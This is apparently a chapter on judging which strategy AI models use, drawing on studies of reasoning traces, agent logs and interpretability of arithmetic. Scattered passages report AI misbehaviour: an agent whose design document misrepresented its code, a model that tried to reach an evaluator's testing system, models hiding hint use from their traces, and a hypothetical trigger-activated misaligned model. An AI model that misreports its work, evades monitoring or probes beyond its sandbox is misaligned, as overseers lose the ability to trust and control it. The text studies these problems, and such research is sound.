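Choosing a model this way is risky for unfamiliar work. When Arda and colleagues excluded the instruction-following and story benchmarks from the training data, their method chose a model that followed instructions correctly only 41 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for a random choice and 73 percent for the strongest single model. Most of the instruction-following questions involved only skills that appeared in the training data, so missing skills don't fully explain the failure. A strategy certificate is most valuable for work that differs from the test, but a profile may be no better than chance at identifying a suitable model for such work.

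More data would not turn such a profile into evidence of strategy. The DINA model and its neural successors take a table of ones and zeros as input, so two models with the same row get the same profile. Suppose one model works out that the two equations with a common root allow $a+b$ to be −1 or 2, and another remembers those values from the published solution. Both get a 1. If the second model has seen many published solutions in algebra and few in geometry, it will do well on algebra problems and badly on geometry, and its profile will look like that of a model with real but uneven skills. To distinguish them, an assessor needs items on which the two strategies would produce different scores, or evidence of how each model did the work.

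## Reading explanations, reasoning traces and work logs

Two models that give the same answers may leave different records of how they reached them. A language model can write out the rule it followed. Many models also produce a *reasoning trace*, the text written while working towards an answer. An *agent*, a model that uses tools such as a file editor over many steps, leaves a log of its actions. Testing researchers have collected similar records from people for decades and have learned much about when to believe them.

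### What people say and do during a test

In a *think-aloud* interview, a person says whatever comes to mind while solving a problem. In 1980, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon described when such reports can be trusted. The person should speak during the task or immediately afterwards, and should report thoughts without explaining or justifying them. Explaining takes extra thought, which can change how the person solves the problem. People can report only what they were attending to, so they can say little about how they use a skill that has become automatic.

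In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described how wrong people's explanations of their own choices can be. They asked 52 people to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40 percent chose the pair on the far right and 12 percent the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

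An assessor can check a person's report of how they solved a problem against something they were not trying to control, such as how long they took. Siegler, who devised the balance-scale rules, did this in 1987 with young children's addition. Earlier researchers believed that children count on from the larger number, for example solving 3 + 9 by starting at nine and counting three more. Average solution times supported this, because they rose with the smaller number. But when Siegler asked children after each problem how they had solved it, they reported this method only 36 percent of the time. On those problems, the size of the smaller number explained 86 percent of the variation in solution times. On problems where they reported another method, it always explained less than 40 percent. The reports predicted the timings, which is good evidence that the reports were mostly accurate.

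Response times can also expose guessing. When a test has no consequences for the people taking it, some answer faster than anyone could read the question. Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong (2005) set a minimum time for each question and treated faster answers as guesses. Those answers were right about as often as random guesses would be.

Computer-based tests can record clicks too. In one problem from PISA 2012, an international survey of fifteen-year-olds, students had to work out which of an air conditioner's three controls changed the temperature and which changed the humidity. The sound method is to vary one control at a time, because a student who moves two at once can't tell which one made the difference. Samuel Greiff, Sascha Wüstenberg and Francesco Avvisati (2015) looked for this method in the click records of 16,219 students from 44 countries and economies. Students who used the method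 did better on that problem and on the problem-solving test as a whole. Click records can reveal a strategy without relying on what students say about themselves, but only if the strategy involves visible actions.

### Rules and answers on ConceptARC

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' answers with the rules the models stated. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a set of 480 built around 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside. The solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new coloured grid, as in the puzzles that Ahn and colleagues gave to people.

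The study, first posted in October 2025, tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models saw each puzzle once as text, with a digit for each colour, and once as images. They had to return a rule in words along with the finished grid. In the main comparison, they had a medium reasoning budget and could run Python code.

The researchers graded each rule by hand. An *intended* rule captures the idea the designers had in mind, an *unintended* rule fits the examples in some other way, and an *incorrect* rule doesn't fit them. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude gave that rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit for their colour, and remove the first two. It fitted the examples only because of the digits the designers had arbitrarily assigned to colours, and it gave the wrong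 answer on the new grid.

| Model | Correct answers, text (%) | Share of those with an unintended or incorrect rule (%) | Correct answers, images (%) | Intended rules, images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 27.2 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 27.6 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 18.6 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

When the puzzles were given as text, about 27 percent of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 percent for people. o3 scored 75.6 percent but gave the intended rule on only about 57 percent of the puzzles, even counting those it answered wrongly, so its score overstated how often it had found the designers' idea.

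However, an unintended rule isn't always a shortcut. In one puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini changed the colour of cells next to an empty area that was connected to the edge of the grid. That is a reasonable way to define "outside", and the rule should work on many similar puzzles, although Beger and colleagues list it as a substitute for the idea of containment. By contrast, in a puzzle that asks for the bottom shape in an overlapping stack, Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule would fail if the bottom shape were solid, so an assessor who reads it knows which separating item to write.

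The human figure is less certain than the models' figures. Beger and colleagues took the human data from an earlier study, which had collected rules only for correct answers. They couldn't classify 18.8 percent of those rules, which were missing or unclear. Leaving these out raises the human figure from 7.3 to 8.9 percent. If all had been unintended or incorrect, the figure would be about 26 percent, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but a firm comparison would need better human data. The people also saw images, so they had no digits to exploit.

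Four graders independently classified 192 rules, and pairs of graders agreed on average about 85 percent of the time. Their average *kappa*, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.70. This level of agreement is good enough to compare groups of answers but leaves doubt about many individual labels.

When the puzzles were shown as images, accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 stated that rule on 40.0 percent of the puzzles but produced the correct grid on only 29.2 percent, often because it misread the image, for example by getting the size of the grid wrong. Yet 30 percent of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. These figures imply that o3 stated the intended rule but produced the wrong grid on about 20 percent of all puzzles, and produced the right grid without the intended rule on about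 9 percent. An assessor who looked only at accuracy would therefore have underestimated o3 on some puzzles and overestimated it on others.

The models didn't always use the same rule for the same puzzle. Beger and colleagues ran 48 test grids three times with each model, using text and no Python. The overall percentages were stable, but the rule got the same label in all three runs in only 54 to 56 percent of cases. One good explanation therefore doesn't show that a system would solve the same puzzle that way again, but a certificate can state how often the system uses an acceptable strategy on a class of tasks.

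Newer models have replaced all three, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The method still applies to any model that can state a rule, but it takes a lot of human work.

### Coding strategies in mathematics

Many mathematics problems have several good solutions, so researchers list the possible strategies for a problem and assign each solution to one of them, which they call *coding*. *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 80 American competition problems, grouping published human solutions by their decisive step into 217 strategies.

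One problem asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. One cube is always left over. A solver can arrange all nine cubes and ignore the last one, since the first eight determine it:

$$\frac{9!}{2!\,3!\,4!}=1260.$$

Another solver might count the towers that leave out a red, a blue or a green cube separately, then add the three counts, 280, 420 and 560. GPT-5.4 instead started with all $3^8$ ways to colour eight cubes, subtracted those with too many of one colour, and added back the ones it had subtracted twice. The coders put this in the same category as the three-case method.

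That category works for comparing broad ideas but is too coarse for a strategy certificate. A solver who uses GPT-5.4's method and forgets to add back the overlaps gets 798. A solver who forgets one of the three cases gets 980, 840 or 700. Because mistakes in the two methods lead to different wrong answers, an assessor would need separate categories for them.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash each labelled the strategy used in 924 solutions. They agreed on 85 percent of them, and people settled the rest. When people checked a sample of the solutions on which the models had agreed, they chose the same strategy as the models 85 percent of the time, so the two models can make the same mistake. GPT-5.4 was also one of the four models under test.

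All four models solved at least 95 percent of the problems when asked for one solution. When Yang and colleagues asked for as many different strategies as possible, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 184 valid ones and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the fewest, 110. Comparing these totals with the 217 strategies on the human list is a little unfair, because many people contributed to that list. Together, the four models found 175 of the human strategies and 50 valid ones that were not on the list. A certificate concerns the strategy a model uses when nobody asks for alternatives, but this experiment measures which strategies it can produce on request.

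*Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary human and model solutions to 4,895 problems by labeling them with strategies from a list of 30. People relied more on symmetry and on adding lines to a figure, while models relied more on algebra and coordinates, especially in geometry. Most solutions received several labels, in no particular order. Labels like "case analysis" are closer to the attributes in a Q-matrix than to complete strategies, because they don't predict an answer.

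Liang and colleagues also gave two small models individual strategies as advice. The strategies that appeared most often in successful solutions were not always the ones that helped most. An assessor therefore can't infer from a strategy's popularity that a particular model can carry it out.

Other researchers label the phases of the work. Alan Schoenfeld developed a scheme for this from hundreds of hours of recordings of people thinking aloud about mathematics. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applied an adapted version to 410,991 sentences from 15 models. GPT-5 labelled each sentence as, for example, planning, exploring, carrying out a step or checking. Its labels matched human labels for 86 percent of the sentences in a test set of 7,067.

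DeepSeek-R1, which writes long reasoning traces, spent 36 percent of its text on carrying out steps and 10 percent on checking. Phi-4, which does not, spent 64 percent on carrying out steps and 4 percent on checking. After exploring an idea, models that solved the problem were more likely to assess their progress or analyse the problem again, while models that failed were more likely to press on or stop. These patterns may help predict errors, but they don't identify a strategy, because someone who arranges all nine cubes and someone who considers three cases may both plan, calculate and check.

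### When the trace doesn't contain the work

A coder can assign a strategy to a trace only if the trace contains the work that led to the answer. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, examined this by giving models a row of identical items, such as the letter *a* repeated with commas between, and asking how many there were. They estimated the length up to which each model usually gave the exact count. They then sampled traces from models that reason in writing, and read every trace with a wrong answer and many with right answers near or above this limit.

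In 434 of the 697 traces with wrong answers, the answer didn't follow from the written reasoning. Some traces described a method without carrying it out, and some gave a number first and then "checked" it until everything agreed. Others were cut off. One model answered 36 when there were 37 items and wrote that it had made several checks, but its trace contained no counting.

Correct answers could be just as detached from the written work. Dai and Fan examined 80 correct answers above the models' usual limits and found no completed count in 30 of them. One model stopped counting at 93, wrote that it had no precise way to check, and answered 198, which was correct. A coder who labelled this trace "counts one by one" because it began that way would have been wrong about how the model reached its answer.

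Even a complete written count can mislead. In 247 of the wrong traces, the model copied out the items or wrote a numbered list, then counted its own text instead of the original row. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) similarly points out that a model counting objects in a picture may place many numbered tags in one step, before it sees any of them on the picture, so the tags don't prove that it inspected the objects one at a time.

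These results don't apply equally to all tasks. Identical items are unusually hard to keep track of in writing, because a note such as "that makes 40" doesn't identify which item was the fortieth. When the items are distinct records in a long text, writing the list can be part of how the model does the task. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports that as Qwen and Gemma models wrote such lists, parts of the network attended mainly to the next record in the text.

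### Reading agents' work logs

When an agent edits a file or runs a program, the software around it can log the action directly, so the assessor depends less on the agent's own account. Wang, Wan and colleagues (July 2026) used such logs in *ArchEval* to study agents that design computer hardware. Their test has 20 tasks, such as writing a rule for which data a processor should discard from its fast memory. A simulator measures how well each design performs. In some runs, the agent received repeated results from the simulator, while in others it saw a result only after submitting a design.

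Wang, Wan and colleagues recorded the agents' commands, edits, test runs and submissions. They then checked whether an agent had run experiments, used information about the workload, stayed within its limits, and submitted the design it described.

The logs showed several things that a performance score would not. On two of six programming tasks without simulator feedback, Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the starter file unchanged. Comparing the files was enough to establish this, without interpreting the agent's intentions. In another run, Gemma 4 31B's design document described a method that used one table of past results to predict a program's next branch, but the agent's code combined two prediction methods and used a third component to choose between them. The simulator tested the code, so an assessor who certified the strategy in the document would have certified something the agent had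 not built.

The logs also showed how much testing the agents did. When they had access to the simulator's code, Gemini 3.5 Flash ran the simulator before its first submission in 60 percent of tasks, Gemma 4 31B in 30 percent and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 15 percent. Wang, Wan and colleagues left GPT-5.5 out of this comparison because its software recorded its actions differently. An assessor should check that a log is complete before treating a missing action as evidence that the agent didn't take it.

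Some questions required interpretation, such as whether an agent based its analysis of the workload on measurements of the actual workload. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote an analysis in 94 percent of the relevant tasks, but Gemma 4 31B judged that only 41 percent of those analyses were based on such measurements. Gemma was itself one of the agents under test, so the 41 percent figure needs a human check.

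Better evidence came from five tasks that differed only in how a group of processors had to exchange data. GPT-5.5 used three different communication methods across the five. The other three agents chose the same one every time, so what they wrote about each workload didn't affect that choice. Like separating items, the tasks tested whether an agent's analysis guides its design.

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has used an automated monitor to look for cheating in test runs. It improved the monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases people had found by hand. In one run, a set-up mistake had made the task impossible, so a score would have recorded only that the model failed. But the model had also written code and run it on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing system.

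### Whether the explanations can be trusted

A *faithful explanation* accurately describes how a model produced its answer. Researchers can test for faithfulness by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether it appears in the explanation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so the hint should appear in a faithful reasoning trace.

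Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model on tasks that rewarded choosing a hinted wrong answer. The model learned to choose it on more than 99 percent of the questions, but in five of six versions of the experiment it mentioned the hint less than 2 percent of the time.

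Finding a shortcut in a trace is therefore much stronger evidence than finding none. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a model used a shortcut, and the model mentions a shortcut in 25 percent of the cases where it uses one. If the trace doesn't mention it, the probability falls only to

$$\frac{0.3\times0.75}{0.3\times0.75+0.7}\approx0.24.$$

Hints are a demanding test because a model can use one without writing anything down. But when a model can't do a long calculation without writing, its trace has to contain at least some of the work. This helps explain why traces can be useful even though they often leave things out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several companies and institutes, calls reading traces a promising but imperfect method that may stop working. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*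 reports that looking for misbehaviour in traces can be far more effective than looking only at actions and answers.

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues proposed three kinds of test for how much a trace reveals. One changes the model's situation, as the hint experiments do, and another looks for a property of the result, such as a deliberate error. The third, which they call a process test, comes closest to what a strategy certificate needs. It uses problems with only a few possible methods and checks whether a reader of the trace can tell which one the model used.

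Reasoning traces from newer models may show less of how they solve a task. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that this ability closely tracks improvements in *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of a model's training. So if a step is missing from the trace, an assessor can't conclude that the model skipped it.

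Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. OpenAI earlier found that several leading models were surprisingly poor at following instructions about what their traces should contain, which suggested they would struggle to hide their reasoning. AISI's December study found that recent models control their traces better when asked. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that the traces of its Astra model reveal less about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Some kinds of training can also make explanations misleading. An assessor therefore has to test the faithfulness of each new model instead of relying on results for an older one.

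### What it means when the answer fits the rule

Beger and colleagues also checked whether each model's grid matched the one its stated rule would produce. In the cases they could assess, the grids matched 92 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the model and on whether it saw text or images. They take this as evidence that the rules are a reasonable guide to how the models solved the puzzles.

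The check rules out some explanations. If the rule and the grid disagree, the model either didn't follow the rule or made a mistake in applying it. But if they agree, the assessor knows only that the stated rule and the strategy the model used give the same answer on that puzzle. The model may have found the answer first and then written a rule to fit it.

One ConceptARC puzzle, in which digits stand for colours, asks for the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the colours that appear least often and choose the one with the second-smallest digit. For the row 3 5 7, this rule and choosing the middle colour both give 5, so the answer can't show which one Claude used. For the row 3 7 5, the middle colour is 7, but Claude's rule still gives 5.

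A match between a model's stated rule and its answer is usually more informative when the answer is wrong, because many different rules can produce the correct grid but few would produce a particular wrong one. Gemini removed the wrong two shapes, but they were the two that its sorting rule picked out, which was good evidence that it had followed the rule.

An assessor can strengthen the check by using the model's stated rule to predict its answers to new puzzles, especially separating items. The model should answer these without seeing its earlier explanation, since it might otherwise follow the rule only because it can read it there. Models often change rules between runs, so the assessor should repeat the test many times and report how often the predictions are correct.

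Even an explanation that predicts every answer correctly may not describe the method the system used, because different sound methods can give the same answers every time. Any correct method of addition produces the same sums, so no one could have learned from the answers alone that Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying while its network added in another way. This mismatch matters if someone plans to use the explanation to predict where the system will make mistakes.

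For some tasks, the system can write its rule as a computer program, and the assessor can take the program's output as the answer. The assessor then knows that the stated rule produced the answer, and can run the program on thousands of new tasks. But if the system writes a new program for every task, the next program may follow a different rule.

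## Looking inside the network for the method it uses

If an assessor can't tell from a system's answers or explanations which method it used, they can examine the network's computation, provided they have access to it. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers made up of small units called *neurons*. Each neuron produces a number, its *activation*, which later layers use. An assessor can read every activation, but a language model has a huge number of them and nobody has labelled what they represent.

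### Testing a proposed mechanism

The assessor first proposes a mechanism, which is a description of the steps the network takes and what each step passes to the next. The assessor then looks for the parts of the network that carry out those steps, changes them, and checks whether the answers change as they would if the description were correct.

Finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) trained *probes* on the activations of Meta's language model Llama3-8B. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a particular fact from the activations. From layer 16 onwards, a probe could recover the answer to an arithmetic problem. This shows that the answer is present by layer 16, but not that later layers use it.

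Nikankin and colleagues used *activation patching* to find out which parts the model uses. They ran the model on one problem, such as 21 + 17, and saved the activations. Then they ran it on another, such as 226 − 68, and replaced one component's activations with the saved ones. If this makes 38 more likely and 158 less likely, the component carries information that affects the answer.

Removing a part of the network shows whether the answers depend on it, and removing everything else shows whether that part is enough by itself. The first test can miss a part if another part does the same job. The most informative change is one after which rival mechanisms would produce different answers, as they do on a separating item.

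### Adding around a circle

The best-understood example is *modular addition*, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. A small network can learn this, and researchers can test the network on every possible input.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind most language models, to add pairs of numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent.

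By then, the network was placing numbers around a circle. Let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ for a whole number $k$, which Nanda and colleagues call a frequency. The network first represents $a$ by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and $b$ in the same way. These are the positions of two points on a circle, at the angles $\theta=w_k a$ and $\varphi=w_k b$. The network then finds the position for the sum of the angles, using the standard identities

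$$\cos(\theta+\varphi)=\cos\theta\cos\varphi-\sin\theta\sin\varphi,$$
$$\sin(\theta+\varphi)=\sin\theta\cos\varphi+\cos\theta\sin\varphi.$$

Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. Sums above 112 need no special treatment, because a full turn around the circle returns to the same point.

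One frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With $k=14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, because $14\times8=112$, which is almost a full turn of 113. The network therefore adds up the scores for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 would score 1.4.

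Nanda and colleagues found that this formula explained 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. They then tested the formula by changing the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the network's error, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70 percent. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values calculated from simple trigonometric formulas, and accuracy did not change.

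The network's first layer also represented the numbers at a sixth frequency, but later layers made no significant use of it. A probe could have found that pattern, and an assessor who relied on the probe alone would have mistaken it for part of the mechanism.

The method was also visible inside the network before it showed in the test scores. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the network gradually developed the circular method while its error on unseen pairs stayed high. Its score on those pairs improved only as it lost what it had memorised.

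*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) repeated the two kinds of removal test on networks trained to do modular arithmetic in several artificial languages. It reports that a small set of frequencies was both necessary for the networks' performance and sufficient to preserve it.

### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that two networks could get every answer right and still work differently. One was a standard transformer. In the other, they fixed the *attention*, the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input contributes, so that it no longer varied with the input.

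The standard network seemed to use the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The other network used a method they call the Pizza. It takes the point halfway between the two numbers' positions on the circle and works out the answer from the direction of that midpoint. The two methods give a possible answer $c$ these scores:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$
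$$Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. If they are almost opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. For example, with 59 numbers in order around a circle, the factor is only 0.027 when $a$ and $b$ differ by 29. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair almost opposite each other on one circle is closer together on another.

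This predicts how each network should fail when it has fewer circles. With one circle left, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, and to zero for particular differences between $a$ and $b$. With three circles, it got 91.4 percent right, while the Clock network still got everything right. When Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula.

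These two methods don't cover every network that learned the task. Only 34 percent of the one-layer networks in the main experiments arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6 to 12 percent of networks with two to four layers did. Zhong and colleagues left the other methods for later study.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one more general method. In their account, each neuron responds when the answer belongs to a particular group of numbers, and combining several groups leaves only one possible answer. They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

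Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. For each frequency, they analysed all the neurons together. In both the Clock and Pizza networks, the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention formed the same flat disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. They found this similarity in hundreds of newly trained networks as well, and concluded that the original Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

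Whether two networks use the same method depends partly on how detailed the description is. McCracken and colleagues point out that two programs can search a network of connections in the same order while storing their lists differently. A strategy certificate needs enough detail to predict the system's answers on the tasks it covers. The general description is enough for an intact network doing modular addition. If the developer plans to compress the network before release, the certificate needs more detail, because the two networks Zhong and colleagues studied behaved differently when they had only three circles.

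Networks that use the same method may differ in how many neurons carry it out. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 using different rules for adjusting their connections. Every rule that led to a general solution produced the same trigonometric method, and their checks found no sign of the Pizza method. But the effective number of first-layer neurons involved ranged from about 154 to 254 out of 256, depending on the rule.

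An assessor therefore can't assume that a list of important neurons still applies after a developer retrains a network. Sager and colleagues also found that networks that spread the work over more neurons lost less performance when random neurons were deleted. In such a network, deleting one neuron and seeing no effect is weak evidence that the neuron plays no part in the method.

### How language models add

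Language models learn arithmetic alongside everything else in their training text, so their methods are harder to isolate. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (*Transformer Circuits Thread*, March 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They broke the model's activations down into *features*, patterns that each respond to something recognisable, and worked out which features influenced which others.

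The researchers found two parallel paths. In one, features that tracked the approximate size of the numbers led to a feature for sums near 92. In the other, features that tracked the last digits, 6 and 9, led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together these gave 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

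The two methods should produce different mistakes. Forgetting to carry makes the answer ten too small, and can happen only when the problem involves carrying. A poor estimate of the size could make the answer ten too small or too large on any problem. For example, 32 + 54 needs no carrying, so an answer of 96 could come from a poor estimate but not from a forgotten carry.

Lindsey and colleagues also tested the last-digit path by changing it. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in some unexpected places, including a list of scientific references where the model was predicting the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It could get that year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. That change would not be expected if the model had simply remembered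 the reference.

Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the research that the features found this way account for only part of what the model does. In another experiment from the same study, on opposites and synonyms, the researchers had to increase some features to six times their normal strength. A change that large could put the model in a state it never reaches in ordinary use, so the result is weaker evidence about its usual method.

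Nikankin and colleagues give a different account of arithmetic, which they studied mainly in Llama3-8B. They describe the model's method as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules that each make some answers more likely. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and makes those answers more likely. Other neurons respond when a number is even or falls within a certain range. No single rule solves the problem, but the rules together usually favour the right answer.

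Nikankin and colleagues first identified the components involved in arithmetic. When they replaced the activations of all other components with average values, the model kept 96 percent of its performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the right answer. In 16 middle and late layers, 200 neurons per layer were enough, about 1.5 percent of the total. Of these 3,200 neurons for each operation, 91 percent matched at least one of the researchers' rules. When they turned off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 points on problems the rule applied to, and by less on other problems.

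This is good evidence that the neurons matter, but it leaves much of the method unexplained. The researchers counted a neuron as following a rule if the problems that activated it overlapped enough with those the rule covered, so the match could be far from exact. They identified the components using only problems the model had answered correctly. When they later looked at wrong answers, they expected fewer relevant neurons but found slightly more, and the neurons' total support for the right answer was only a little lower than on problems the model got right. An assessor could not yet use this list of rules to predict reliably which problems the model would get wrong.

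In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized language models represented numbers along a *helix*, a shape like a coiled spring. A number's position around the coils captures repeating patterns, such as its last digit, while its position along the spring captures its size. They propose that the models add by a version of the Clock method. One of the models, GPT-J, got 80.5 percent of two-digit additions right, according to IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics. An exact Clock would get them all right, so GPT-J's errors also need an explanation.

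The three accounts overlap. Claude's last-digit features repeat every ten numbers, like positions around a circle, and its approximate features resemble the neurons in Llama3-8B that respond to ranges. Nikankin and colleagues accept that language models use repeating patterns but consider them only part of the mechanism. The studies also examined different models, so one account may not fit them all. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models can represent numbers in similar ways and still function differently. Finding a helix in a new model therefore doesn't establish how it adds.

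*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B handles months, days and hours. To find the month six months after August, the model adds in base ten, getting 8 + 6 = 14, and then converts 14 to February, rather than adding around a circle of twelve. The study isolated 28 neurons involved in this addition and found that the model uses the same mechanism for months, days and hours. An assessor would want to test the addition and the conversion separately, since either could fail.

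*The Shape of Addition* (2026) used probes to study carrying and traced most errors to it. The researchers infer that the model missed a carry when a digit in the answer is one too low, and that it added an unneeded carry when the digit is one too high. This assumes that the model adds the digits themselves correctly, which they checked separately. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a similar account of errors in long additions, in which random variation pushes an internal carry signal over the boundary between two digits. If this account is right, errors should be most common when the signal is close to a boundary, and an assessor could write problems to test that.

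### From a mechanism to a guarantee

An assessor who understands a network's mechanism may be able to prove something about its accuracy. Gross and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They studied transformers with one attention layer and no other processing layers, trained to find the largest number in a short list.

An assessor could prove how accurate such a network is by running it on every possible list. With 64 possible numbers and four places, there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, lists. If the assessor knows that the network works by giving most of its attention to the largest number and copying it, they can instead check how strongly the network prefers the larger number in each pair and whether it copies each number correctly. There are only $64^2=4096$ ordered pairs, although a full proof also has to account for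 the positions of the numbers and the combined effect of the others in the list.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general procedure. A program called a *verifier* takes the network's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its connections) and an explanation of how the network works. It returns a minimum accuracy the network is guaranteed to achieve on a given set of inputs. The aim is to make this minimum as high as possible with as little computation as possible.

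The verifier has to assume the worst about any part of the network that the explanation leaves out. Suppose the explained parts put the right answer at least 10 points ahead, and each unexplained part could reduce this lead by up to 2. With three unexplained parts, the verifier can still guarantee a lead of 4. With six, the lead could fall by 12, so the proof fails, even though the parts may partly cancel out in practice. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of errors as a key obstacle to short proofs.

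They found preliminary evidence that understanding the mechanism better makes proofs shorter. A higher guaranteed minimum performance also indicates that the explanation matches the network more closely. However, they could not greatly shorten the part of the proof about what the attention mechanism passes on. They left larger networks, and those with the additional layers that language models normally have, for future work.

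Such a proof guarantees accuracy, but testing the network on every input would guarantee it at least as strongly and show nothing about the method. A short proof is evidence about the method because it can skip most inputs only by relying on the explanation of how the network works. The proof must also be about the trained network itself. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) instead proves that idealised networks made from simple waves almost surely reach perfect accuracy on modular addition as they grow infinitely wide. This supports the idea that the method can work, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular trained network.

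### Evaluations based on understanding

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed making understanding the model part of safety testing more generally. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, he supports behavioural tests for measuring what a model can do, but is fundamentally concerned about using them to judge *alignment*, whether a model's aims match what its developers intend. A model could behave well in every test but badly in a situation that testers can't create. For example, it might misbehave only when shown the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen because it is extremely hard to factor.

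Hubinger therefore proposes that, alongside behavioural tests, developers should have to show that they understand a model well enough to explain why it will not be dangerous. The required level of understanding would rise with the model's capabilities. He hopes this standard would direct much more effort towards understanding models.

It is hard to decide what counts as sufficient understanding. One option is to ask developers to predict how a model will behave on new tasks, but success on tasks that testers can create may not carry over to those they can't. Causal tests have a similar weakness if they only show that an explanation works on average over ordinary inputs. Compact proofs cover the worst case, but Gross and colleagues produced them only for very small networks. A strategy certificate requires less than Hubinger's proposal because it covers a defined set of tasks. Causal tests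 on a fair sample of those tasks are therefore useful evidence, though they can't rule out a rare trigger that the sample doesn't contain.

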